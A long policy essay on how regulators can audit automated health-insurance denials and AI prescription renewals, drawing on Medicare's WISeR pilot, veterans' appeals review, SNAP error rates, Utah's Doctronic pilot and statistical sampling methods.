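
### Medicare's safeguards

CMS requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal, but software may approve a request on its own. The clinicians work for the companies that earn money from refusals. CMS's conflict-of-interest rules require these companies to disclose financial interests and show that their owners have no clear conflict, but the rules don't remove the incentive in the payment formula.

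Other safeguards reduce that incentive. A company loses its payment if the doctor wins an appeal or resubmits the request successfully, and doctors can resubmit as often as they like. A company can earn only one payment per patient and service, so repeated refusals add work but no income. CMS argues that this rewards getting the first decision right. That is true when the doctor persists, but if the doctor gives up, the company keeps the payment for a wrongful refusal and has no further work to do.

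CMS also audits whether decisions follow Medicare's coverage rules, and includes the results in a quality score that affects the company's pay. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, describes records that EFF obtained by suing CMS. According to EFF, they show that a low quality score cuts payments by only 5% to 10%. A company that lost 10% could recover the loss by refusing about 11% more requests of the same value. CMS can also withhold all payments or expel a company from the pilot, which would be much stronger deterrents if CMS is willing to use them.

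### What the pilot has shown so far

The early results vary, and they don't suggest that every company refuses as many requests as it can. EFF found that Virtix Health, the company for Washington, refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. But in Texas, companies approved 62% of requests in their first decisions, and the share rose to 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis relayed by AASM, a society of sleep medicine specialists. If "human review" means the clinicians' check before a refusal, the clinicians did not just confirm the first decisions, since they approved more than half of the requests that had failed at first. If the rise came from resubmissions, doctors had to submit those requests again to get them approved.

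CMS noticed problems quickly. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March. It told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, and it questioned Virtix's "denial patterns". Most of the problems it raised were delays, missing letters and unfinished software, which it could detect from status reports and doctors' complaints. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that patients lost necessary care.

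Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* responds to some of these concerns. The company says that board-certified physicians examine the chart in cases that need more review, and that its average turnaround fell from 8.97 days to 0.51 days by the eleventh week. It blames most refusals on incomplete documentation. The faster turnaround must have helped patients who were waiting, but it does not show that the decisions were right.

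The most recent results come from a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in JAMA in October, that compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Spinal injections fell by 15.0% relative to other states, and the other WISeR services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that the researchers found no significant change in services that did not require approval, which makes the pilot the likely cause. But Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the care patients no longer received was wasteful or necessary.

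Reading files would answer part of that question. At the Maryland coordinator's cost, an audit of 250 refusals from each of the six companies would cost between $55,000 and $222,000. At $194 each, the 20,000 refusals by just two companies would have earned those companies $3.9 million. CMS's own audits may already contain the answer, but Healthcare Dive reported in June that lawmakers were asking when the agency would release them. The audits would still miss patients whose doctors stopped requesting the services.

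The pilot may also have produced wrongful approvals. According to EFF, shortly before the launch the Ohio company, Innovaccer, told CMS it would automatically approve all requests until its software was ready. Nobody in Ohio would have suffered a wrongful denial during that time, but Medicare may have paid for the wasteful care that the pilot was meant to prevent.

### Insurer, vendor, regulator or outside body

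Whoever reads the files needs access to the evidence and no reason to prefer one answer. The four obvious candidates have these in different proportions:

| Reader | Access to evidence | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | The whole file, staff notes and the tool's recommendation | A low error rate avoids payments and penalties |
| Software vendor | The data the tool received and how it processed them | A low error rate helps to sell the tool |
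| Regulator | Whatever it can make the insurer hand over | No profit from a verdict, but perhaps a policy to defend |
| Outside review body | Whatever the insurer or regulator sends | Depends on who chooses and pays it |

Insurers can check their own reviewers often and cheaply. MCHP, a health plan, uses the 8-and-30 method to check each employee who reviews hospital stays, with a pass mark of 90% on the first eight files. At the Maryland coordinator's cost, reviewing those eight files would cost between $300 and $1,200. These checks can show that one employee applies the criteria differently from the others, but are less likely to show that the whole department misunderstands the criteria.

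Vendors are best placed to find out why a tool failed, because they can rerun the same request. They may also read files to check approvals. Virtix Health's *Introducing the WISeR Gold Carding Program* explains that the company exempts doctors and suppliers from review for a year if it has approved at least 80% of their requests. It then re-reads up to ten of their claims. That might catch abuse of the exemption, but a vendor should not be the only judge of its own tool's error rate.

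A regulator can demand records and has no sales to protect, but it isn't always neutral. CMS audits the decisions of the companies in its WISeR pilot, but it also designed the pilot, chose the companies and wants the pilot to save money. Maryland's Insurance Administration would have had no such stake in an insurer's software, but with one coordinator it would have lacked expertise in most specialties.

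Washington State's rules for appeals show how an outside body can provide that expertise. Under the Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 284-43A-070* (2023), independent review organisations judge disputed denials from written records, free from influence by the parties or the state government. The insurance commissioner may investigate the organisations but has no say in individual cases. The organisations must also phrase their questions to reviewers to encourage a yes or no answer. The code's *Criteria and considerations for independent review determinations* limits when reviewers may override a health plan's standards for medical necessity, so reviewers cannot reject a standard just because they prefer a different treatment.

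These organisations decide appeals, but a regulator could also send them a random sample of denials. When several reviewers judge a case, Washington requires that they have an opportunity to exchange ideas. That rule would need to change for audits. An auditor should collect each reviewer's verdict before any discussion, because a persuasive reviewer may lead the others into the same mistake.

The regulator should probably draw the sample and pay outside clinicians the same fee whatever they decide. The insurer and the vendor can explain any errors after the clinicians have recorded their verdicts. A flat fee rewards fast reading, so the regulator should include some test files with known answers. The regulator should also choose the clinicians, because a body that depends on insurers for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

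### What a licence guarantees

A licence shows that someone has met the entry requirements of a health profession and answers to a licensing board that can discipline them. This is useful because case-file reviewers need to understand medical records and keep them confidential. But HB 1385 specified only a "licensed health care professional", which could mean a nurse, a dentist or a surgeon. The licence would not show that the reviewer knew the insurer's coverage rules, agreed with other reviewers or had no financial interest in the result.

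A licence also doesn't guarantee that a reviewer has enough time. TechTarget reports EFF's argument that human review protects patients only if reviewers have time to evaluate requests and the authority to override the AI. An auditor can check whether they had time without opening a file. At half an hour each, the 20,000 refusals by the two WISeR companies would have taken 10,000 hours, or 25 clinicians working full-time for three months. If the companies had employed only five clinicians between them, each refusal would have received an average of six minutes, even if every reviewer had a licence.

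## Does reading files lead to better decisions?

Correcting wrongly decided files and correcting the process that produced them are separate tasks, and an auditor may manage only one. Suppose an insurer issues 12,000 denials, 13% of them wrong, and an auditor reads 250 chosen at random. If the insurer then pays for every request the auditor finds was wrongly denied, about 33 patients benefit. About 1,530 other wrongly denied patients still go without payment, and next month's patients face the same tool. To help them, someone has to find out why the 33 denials were wrong and then change the software, the criteria or the staff's instructions.

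Researchers have rarely tested whether either happens. The best test comes from an American agency that picked decisions for review at random for more than a decade.

### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears cases from veterans who dispute a decision on their benefits, usually disability compensation. In the period studied, about 90 judges decided some 50,000 cases a year. A veteran who loses can appeal to a federal court, which often remands the case (sends it back for the Board to decide again).

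In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme to measure accuracy and reduce remands. A team of full-time attorneys checked a random sample of between 5% and 10% of draft decisions by the Board's judges for legal errors. When the attorneys found one, they wrote the judge a memo suggesting a correction before the decision went out.

*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used the Board's records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 to test whether the review worked. One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the review office. Attorneys read a random selection of drafts, so reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been otherwise alike, and any later difference could be attributed to the review. The researchers found no appreciable effect on appeals or remands. Their estimates were precise, so a small sample does not explain the result.

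Meanwhile, the Board was reporting that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers for Stanford's economic policy institute, compares this with the court's rulings. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had marked error-free, the court reversed or remanded three quarters of them. In the same decisions, the reviewers found defective reasoning only one-sixth as often as the court did.

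These figures largely explain the lack of effect. At a reported accuracy of 94%, the reviewers would flag 60 of every 1,000 drafts. Even if the judges corrected all 60, the other 940 would go out unchanged.

The court's figures are an imperfect measure of wrong decisions, though. Veterans choose which cases to appeal, and a remand does not mean that the veteran deserved the benefit. In *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony to Congress on behalf of its audit office, GAO, Curda (2023) reported that about three quarters of the reasons for remands in later years concerned inadequate explanations, and a badly explained decision can still be right. Many remands also follow an agreement between the two sides, without a judge examining the case. But the programme's own goal was to reduce remands, and it failed to do so.

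The experiment also provides better evidence about correcting files than about correcting the process. If a memo taught a judge to write better decisions in general, the judge's unreviewed cases would improve along with the reviewed ones, and comparing the two groups would not reveal it. Evidence on that kind of learning is weaker and not encouraging. From 2019 to 2022, the court still remanded, at least in part, more than 80% of the cases that reached it.

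### Why the reviewers passed so many drafts

Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. The attorneys who looked for errors also produced the Board's accuracy rate, so each error they found made the Board look worse. According to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, the Board's performance measures affected its funding. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argued in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress. Ames told SIEPR that some of the Board's best attorneys were producing "an essentially arbitrary number" when they could have been reducing errors.

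The Board's accuracy rate was high partly because of how it defined an error. By 2004, the rate counted only faults that the Board expected would lead the court to reverse or remand a decision. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* records that the Board adopted this rule on GAO's advice. The advice was reasonable, since a misspelt name should not count the same as a missed medical report. But reviewers who have to predict what a court will do can easily be too optimistic. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, warned that reviewers may adopt such a standard on paper and apply a much more lenient one. The court sent back most of the appealed decisions that the Board's reviewers had passed, which suggests that they were not predicting its rulings well.

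Workload probably contributed too. A typical case has thousands of pages of exhibits, and judges had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week. The Board's output rose by 62% in a year, from 52,661 decisions in 2017 to 85,288 in 2018, yet its reported accuracy barely changed, at 94%. The judges may have coped remarkably well, or the measure may be insensitive.

Curda found similar problems in the Board's more recent reviews. The attorneys looked only for errors that the Board called "undebatable", and they could send a judge a memo about an error only if the team's chief and most of its members agreed. In fiscal year 2022, they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the Board's newer appeals system, an accuracy rate of 91.9% against a target of 92%. Judges were free to ignore the memos, and the Board did not check whether they did. One type of error, deciding an issue outside the Board's jurisdiction,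 fell from about 20% of all errors to 4% within a year. Officials did not know why, so they could not tell whether anything they had done was worth repeating.

The Board has since fixed part of this. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023, since updated) reports that judges now have 10 days to state whether they will correct an error, and that most agree to correct it. In March 2025 the Board was still working on a plan to study the causes of common errors. It rejected GAO's advice to study whether its judges decide consistently, citing their independence. The Board can now follow up on individual files, but it has not yet shown that this improves decisions in the files it doesn't review.

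### From judges to software

People made all of the decisions in this study, so it cannot show how well reviewers would improve an automated tool. A judge may learn something from a memo about one case, whereas a faulty tool will repeat its error until someone changes it. But one repair changes every later decision, while the Board had to persuade about 90 judges. The Board refused to study consistency in order to protect judicial independence, and an insurer cannot give that reason for software.

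Insurer staff who both look for a tool's errors and report its accuracy to the regulator have almost the same conflict of interest as the Board's attorneys, and the same reason to read files generously.

The Social Security Administration, which decides disability claims, made better use of its reviews. By the early 2000s it had learned that judges kept making the same mistakes even after cases were sent back to them. Its appeals body then sorted the reasons for these remands into 156 types of error, gave each a code, and mapped which offices and issues produced the most errors. This led to targeted training, as Ho and colleagues describe in their 2021 report. It also revealed that some persistent errors came from ambiguous policies, which the agency clarified. Retraining judges would not have made those policies clearer, and reviewers could not have learned from any single file that judges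 across the country were misreading them.

The report describes good practice but does not prove that decisions improved. Gerald Ray, one of its three authors, had been a senior official in the appeals body. The report also cites a field study of health inspectors who visited premises together and reviewed each other's work, after which their inspections became more accurate and consistent. But those inspectors got comments while they were still deciding, and an insurer's auditor usually arrives months after the decision.

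### Food aid and the price of an error

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food-aid programme, goes further than reading files. Every month, each state draws a random sample of households that receive benefits, and its reviewers investigate them afresh. They read the case record, interview the household, and check facts such as wages with employers. Federal staff repeat some of these reviews, and the US Department of Agriculture uses any differences to adjust the state's error rate. Leaving aside small errors, which don't count, the rate is:

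payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) ÷ benefits issued

The error rate adds overpayments and underpayments together instead of subtracting one from the other. For fiscal year 2024 the national rate was 10.9%, of which 9.3 percentage points were overpayments. The rate includes honest mistakes by households and staff, so it is not a fraud rate. States with a rate of 6% or more must plan how to correct the causes. The rules therefore link errors found in the sampled files to plans for fixing the process, which the Board's programme did not do.

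Until 2018 the federal government paid bonuses to states with low error rates, and it can penalise states whose rates stay well above the national average. State reviewers who found many errors could therefore cost their own state millions of dollars.

In 2015 the Department of Agriculture's inspector general reported that states were biasing their error rates downwards. Some had hired consultants or set up committees to re-examine cases in which a reviewer had found an error and look for reasons to reduce or remove it. This second review could only lower the error rate, and the states did not look as hard at cases that had passed.

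The department then found problems with the data from 42 of 53 state agencies and published no national rate for 2015 or 2016. The rate was 3.7% for 2014 and 6.3% for 2017. Worse decisions may explain part of that rise, but more honest counting probably explains much of it. Several states also paid to settle federal claims over their reporting, including Virginia and Wisconsin, which each paid about $7 million in 2017.

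A law of July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, raises the stakes enormously. The federal government has until now paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under the law as enacted, a state's share from fiscal year 2028 depends on its error rate:

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

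A state that issues $1 billion in benefits a year would pay nothing with an error rate of 5.9% and $50 million with a rate of 6.0%. If its sample contains 1,000 households with equal benefits, one household that should have received nothing accounts for that difference. A reviewer's verdict on a single file could therefore change what the state owes by $50 million, before any federal adjustment. The random selection of households could easily move the rate by more than 0.1 percentage points.

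States now have a much stronger reason both to improve their decisions, by training staff or checking wages against better data, and to read the sampled files leniently. Either would lower the reported rate, and only the federal re-reviews can show which one did, so those re-reviews now matter far more. Some states even have a reason to want a worse rate for a while, because the law postpones the charge by one or two years for states with rates above about 13.3%.

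A state can also lower the rate without making better decisions, because the rate covers only households that receive benefits and leaves out families wrongly turned away. States review a sample of refusals too, but the results don't affect their share of the cost. A state that demands more payslips will probably make fewer overpayments, but it will also lose some eligible families who can't produce the payslips in time. A regulator that fined insurers only for wrongful approvals would encourage them to do the same.

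### The case against relying on individual review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee these tools. He argued that the policies assume abilities people have not shown, since experiments find that people often follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. He also argued that human oversight makes flawed tools look safe, so agencies can adopt tools they should have rejected and blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

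He would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence before the agency went ahead.

Law professor Evelyn Douek criticizes individual review on different grounds in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), which is about how online platforms decide what to remove. She argues that the most important choices come before the ruling on any single post, such as how sensitive to make the automated filters and which kind of mistake to tolerate. Correcting decisions one post at a time leaves those choices unchanged and distracts people from them. In her view, critics and regulators tend to picture moderation as a court-like series of rulings on single posts, with appeals to correct mistakes, but platforms make far too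 many decisions for that approach to work.

An insurer makes the same kind of choice when it decides how much evidence its tool requires to approve a request. Requiring more evidence produces more wrongful denials and fewer wrongful approvals, and an auditor who reads one wrongly denied request cannot tell whether the balance between the two is right. Social Security's experience also supports Douek, because years of sending individual cases back hardly changed how its judges decided.

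### Replies to Green and Douek

One reply is that each person has a claim to a correct decision. A tool's average accuracy doesn't help a patient who is wrongly denied a scan, and a wrongly refused operation usually matters more than a wrongly deleted post. This is a good argument for appeals, which are open to everyone with a denial, but a weak one for audits, because they leave most patients' files unread. In their 2021 report, Ho and colleagues interpret the constitutional right to due process as protecting the accuracy of the whole system more than accuracy in each case. On that view, an agency has a duty both to let people challenge their own decisions and to look for the mistakes that nobody challenges.

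A better reply to Douek is that designers need evidence from files to change a system. Nobody would have thought to look for the wrong taxpayer number in an insurer's claims software until inspectors requested the file on a $108 claim. Social Security could map its errors only because people had read decisions and recorded what was wrong with each. Douek's argument is therefore an objection only to audits that stop at individual cases.

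Supporters of case-file review can answer Green's first objection by pointing out that auditing decisions afterwards differs from signing off each one. An auditor has time for blinding, second readers and test files, unlike a clinician with a queue of urgent requests. These precautions come close to providing the evidence that Green wants to see before anyone relies on human oversight. Without them, his objection applies to auditors as well, because they are also subject to automation bias.

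His worry about false legitimacy is harder to answer. The Board's attorneys were experienced, worked full-time on reviews and read a random sample, yet their reviews mainly produced a number that made the Board look better than it was. Publishing more about the reviews would help. Ho, Marcus and Ray recommended that agencies release data on the reviewed decisions, with names removed, so that outsiders can test a reported accuracy rate. Medical files are harder to anonymise than a list of verdicts, but a regulator could at least publish the readers' instructions, the number of errors of each type and the readers' scores on the test files.

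### What should follow a finding

The patient described earlier was denied an MRI scan because the tool ignored a scanned letter. If the auditor only reverses her denial, the audit has achieved only what an appeal could have, at great expense. For the audit to achieve more, the finding has to lead to four further steps.

The insurer should first search for similar cases. Its database may not record the contents of a scanned letter, but it should record which requests had one attached. Suppose the search finds 900 denials in which the tool did not read an attachment. An independent reader could review 60 of these at random, and if 12 are wrong, about 180 of the 900 probably are. That would show that the fault is serious, but not which patients it affected, so someone would still have to reopen all 900.

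The repair depends on the cause. The vendor might update the tool to read scans, or the insurer might send every request with a scanned attachment to staff. If the readers had instead found that clinicians were misunderstanding an unclear rule, rewriting the rule would help more than changing the software. Until the tool is fixed, the insurer could stop it from marking requests with scanned attachments as failing, so that no more patients are denied for this reason.

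A retest should show whether the repair worked. The insurer can run the new version on the 900 old requests, but it should also test a random sample of others, including requests that the old version rightly refused. A tool that now reads letters may misread some and approve scans for patients who do not qualify. The regulator should choose the test cases, for the same reason it should choose the original sample. A few months later, the regulator should draw new files to see how clinicians are responding to the repaired tool.

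The fourth step is redress for the people already harmed. The insurer should start by contacting patients who still need the scan, since most people never appeal. Patients who paid for a scan should get their money back. Michigan could remedy many of its false fraud findings with refunds because the state had taken money. But approval may come too late for a patient whose leg grew weaker during the months without a scan. An audit rule should at least require the insurer to tell her that its denial was wrong, so that she can seek compensation.

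Each step needs a deadline and someone outside the insurer to confirm that it happened. The Board of Veterans' Appeals now tracks what its judges say they will do about an error. A regulator reviewing an automated tool can ask for stronger evidence: the list of reopened cases, the results of the retest and the number of patients who received the care or the money.

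## How can statistics and file review be combined?

Suppose an insurer's tool contributes to 50,000 denials a year, and a regulator can pay experts to read only 400 of the files. Statistics can help the regulator choose which 400 to read and draw conclusions about the other 49,600.

### Choosing where to look

The insurer's data can help auditors find where wrong denials are likely. Its denial rate for one service may be far higher than other insurers' rates, or denials may jump in the week after a software update. If most appeals against a certain kind of denial succeed, the unappealed denials of that kind are worth reading too.

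Say that clues like these point to 5,000 of the 50,000 denials. The auditor draws 200 files at random from this suspicious group and 200 from the rest, with these results:

| | Suspicious denials | Other denials |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in the group | 5,000 | 45,000 |
| Files read | 200 | 200 |
| Files found wrong | 100 | 20 |
| Denials that each file represents | 25 | 225 |
| Estimated wrong denials in the group | 2,500 | 4,500 |

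The experts found 120 wrong denials in 400 files, or 30%. That is not the tool's error rate, because the auditor read one in 25 of the suspicious denials but only one in 225 of the others. To correct for this, the auditor weights each file by the number of denials it represents, as HHS OIG did in its 2022 Medicare review:

estimated wrong denials = (100 × 25) + (20 × 225) = 7,000

The error rate is therefore 7,000 out of 50,000, or 14%.

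A simple random sample of 400 would have contained about 56 wrong denials. Targeting more than doubled the number of errors found, which helps an auditor who wants to know why denials go wrong. But it made the estimate of the overall rate slightly less precise. The standard error, which is about half the 95% margin of error, was 1.9 percentage points and would have been 1.7 with the simple random sample.

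The weights work only if the auditor knows each file's chance of selection. An auditor who picks the 200 most worrying files by hand, or who reads none of the other 45,000, may find many errors but cannot calculate an overall error rate.

Reading only suspicious files would also miss most of the wrong denials in the example, because 4,500 of the 7,000 are in the group that looked normal. Clues come only from problems that are already visible, and auditors who follow appeals will mainly find patients with persistent doctors. If every insurer in a state uses a tool that ignores scanned letters, no insurer's denial rate will stand out. When the clue is a gap between two groups of patients, the auditor also needs to compare denied files with approved ones, as the fair-lending examiners did.

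### Correcting a cheap check

Statistics can also extend the experts' verdicts to files they did not read. Imagine a program that checks all 50,000 denials for signs of error, such as a diagnosis that should have satisfied the criteria. It costs little to run but is often wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to use such a check without trusting it. The check supplies a first estimate from all the cases, and a random sample of expert verdicts then shows how far off it is:

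estimate = average of the check over all cases + average of (expert − check) over the sample

The expert and the check each score the denial in a file as 1 (wrong) or 0 (correct). Survey statisticians have long used the same idea, which they call the "difference estimator". The 2023 paper extended it to many other kinds of estimate and to predictions from any machine-learning model.

In this example, the check flags 4,500 of the 50,000 denials, or 9%. The experts read a simple random sample of 400:

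| | Check flags the denial | Check passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: wrong | 24 | 28 | 52 |
| Experts: correct | 8 | 340 | 348 |
| Total | 32 | 368 | 400 |

The experts judge 13% of the denials in the sample to be wrong, but the check flags only 8%, so the check is 5 points too low. The check flags 9% of all denials, and adding the 5 points gives an estimate of 14%. This is higher than the experts' 13% because flagged files are more often wrong, and the sample happened to contain a smaller share of them than the full list.

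The precision depends on how much the difference between expert and check varies from file to file. The difference is 1 for 28 files, −1 for 8 and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 36 ÷ 400 − 0.05², or 0.0875. The standard error is √(0.0875 ÷ 400), about 1.5 points, compared with √(0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 400), about 1.7 points, for the experts alone. To reach 1.5 points without the check, the experts would have to read about 115 more files. At an hour per file and the Maryland coordinator's cost of $74 an hour, the extra reading would cost about $8,500, so the check saves money if it costs less than 17 cents per denial.

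The gain is modest because this check misses more than half of the wrong denials. If it had disagreed with the experts on only eight files, four in each direction, the standard error would fall to 0.7 points and the check would help as much as reviewing about 1,800 extra files. A check whose flags were unrelated to the experts' verdicts would raise the standard error to 2.2 points, higher than with no check. In *PPI++* (2023), Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic solved this problem by giving the check less weight when it predicts the experts' verdicts poorly. In the example, the best weight is about two-thirds, which raises the gain from 115 files to almost 170.

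The formula is valid only if the sample is random or has known weights, and if the check was not tuned on the files used to correct it. It does not remove the experts' own mistakes from the estimate and, like the Rogan-Gladen estimator, it corrects only the total.

### Utah's shrinking review

A new tool has no track record, so a regulator might require people to read every case at first and fewer later if it performs well. Utah is trying this with software from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions. The software asks patients about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health, then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. These decisions are clinical rather than about coverage, but the state must also decide how many cases people have to read.

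Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) with Doctronic in October 2025. For the first 250 patients, a physician had to review each prescription renewal before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians would review every decision afterwards. From then on, they would read 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

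By the rule of three, if 250 cases contained no serious errors, the rate of such errors would probably be below 1.2%. But the patients could have been taking any mix of about 190 drugs, so the system might have begun to renew blood thinners on its own after physicians had checked only a handful of those renewals.

In January, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described a stricter rule, with physicians reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. The signed agreement did not require that, but the state has since changed the agreement. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now advances separately after 250 prescriptions, and only with the office's approval. The state also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

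In October 2026, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a physician still had to approve every renewal, so the review had not yet been reduced. The agreement's 12-month term ended that month, and the state would have to decide whether to extend it.

### What the first results show

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of the pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Doctronic's application had cited a study, co-written by its founders, in which the system's treatment plans matched clinicians' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits. The tasks differ,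 but the gap between the two agreement rates is a good reason to test a tool on the task it will perform.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a higher figure as well. A second physician read the cases in which the first wanted more information, and in 97% of all recommended renewals at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This second review could only improve the figure, as in the states that re-examined only the food-aid cases with errors. A fairer test would also give the second physician a random sample of the renewals the first approved.

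Some of the 9% is probably ordinary disagreement between doctors. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, the State of Utah reported that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, they were judging a recommendation the system had already made, and they relied on the information it had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new symptom, they had no answer to review. The state has begun an independent review.

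Reading renewals one at a time may also miss harm that builds up slowly. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Each renewal could look reasonable to a reviewer. The agreement limits the number of renewals before a patient must see a clinician, but an auditor would have to follow patients over time to learn whether the limit is low enough.

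### When should review shrink?

Doctronic's agreement lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. Two later pilots have one. Legion Health's system renews psychiatric drugs, and Nolla Health's prescribes acne creams and gels, including to patients who have never used them. The terms for Legion come from a page by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and those for Nolla from Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026):

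| Pilot | Physicians review every case beforehand | Physicians review every case afterwards | Later review | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions per medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% a month | No figure in the signed agreement |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95%, and no missed hard stops |

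A system passes Legion's first test if physicians disagree with it in at most four of 250 cases. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% has a 13% chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 1% has an 11% chance of failing. The test is reasonably good if the physicians judge independently, but physicians who work for the company have a reason to agree with the system so that it passes.

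Nolla's second condition is weaker than it sounds. A hard stop is a fact about the patient, such as a reason not to take the drug, that should make the system refer the case to a physician. If only five of the first 100 patients have a hard stop, a system that misses a fifth of hard stops still has a 33% chance of catching all five (0.8⁵). The state could test for missed hard stops much better with invented patients who all have one.

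The last stage samples 10% of files, which means 30 a month for a company with 300 monthly renewals and 3,000 for one with 30,000, although both would need about the same number for the same precision. It would be better to set a number of files for each medication group.

Review should also expand again when an update changes which cases the system approves, with the system returning to the first stage at least for the drugs affected. Physicians considered the Doctronic system overcautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. A tuned system might well serve patients better, but the 91% agreement rate applies only to the version before tuning. Michelle Mello has warned that vendors may change a tool significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again, TechTarget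 reports.

### Can language models read every file?

A language model can read letters and clinical notes in addition to codes, so it could be a much better check than the simple program in the earlier example. If it were good enough, an insurer might propose dropping the expert readers altogether.

Boussina and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures*, tested a language model on a demanding chart review task: checking whether hospitals followed a long list of steps in treating patients with severe sepsis. Hospitals must report this, and trained staff normally read the records to find out. The model agreed with the staff in 90 of 100 cases. Experts reviewed the other ten and attributed four of the disagreements to staff error.

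In *VeriFact* (2025), Chung and colleagues had a model check whether a patient's record supported statements about their hospital stay. The model agreed with a verdict settled by several clinicians on up to 92.7% of statements, while the highest agreement between two clinicians was 88.5%. This doesn't quite show that the model judged the statements better than the clinicians did, because such a verdict contains fewer random mistakes than one clinician's and is therefore easier to agree with.

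Newer models would probably do better on both tasks. But neither study involved judging whether a request met an insurer's coverage rules, and a model with a high average score can still fail on the few files that matter most. A regulator could test a model with the same known-answer files it gives to human readers.

The greater danger is that the checking model makes the same mistakes as the tool it audits. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so buying the checker from another vendor may not help much.

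Suppose a tool issues 10,000 denials, of which 1,000 are wrong, half of them because the tool could not read faint scans. A checking model catches 80% of the other 500 but cannot read faint scans either. If it flags no correct denials, it will report 400 wrong ones, an error rate of 4% instead of 10%. Running the model on every file does not help, because it will still miss the errors caused by faint scans.

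Under Doctronic's agreement, the company's own monitoring platform uses a language model to evaluate every patient interaction. The agreement does not require this model to differ from the one it evaluates. The monitoring model may catch many errors, but its pass rate alone would be poor evidence of safety.

Shared errors do much less damage if the model supplements the experts. When the model misses wrong denials, its verdicts differ from the experts', and the formula for the corrected estimate uses those differences to add the missed denials back. The estimate becomes less precise, but it is not biased towards the tool. This only works if the experts open the original documents. If they read a summary or transcript written by the same model, they will not see the faint scan either.

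### A specimen audit

A regulator could combine these methods in a yearly audit of one tool. The insurer would first supply a list of every request the tool handled, including automatic approvals and withdrawn requests. Each entry would record the software version, the tool's recommendation, the final decision and the documents available that day. The regulator would compare the list with some doctors' own records to find missing requests, and then draw the files itself:

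| Part of the audit | Readings | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random core of denials | 400 | Measures the rate of wrongful denials |
| Random approvals | 150 | Looks for wrongful approvals |
| Targeted denials | 100 | Investigates groups with suspicious statistics |
| Test files with known answers | 50 | Measures the readers' accuracy |
| Second readings of random core files | 100 | Measures agreement between readers |

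At an hour each, these 800 readings would take half of the Maryland coordinator's year and cost about $59,000, not counting specialists' fees or file preparation. The 150 approvals are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but reviewing them gives a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 2% of all approvals.

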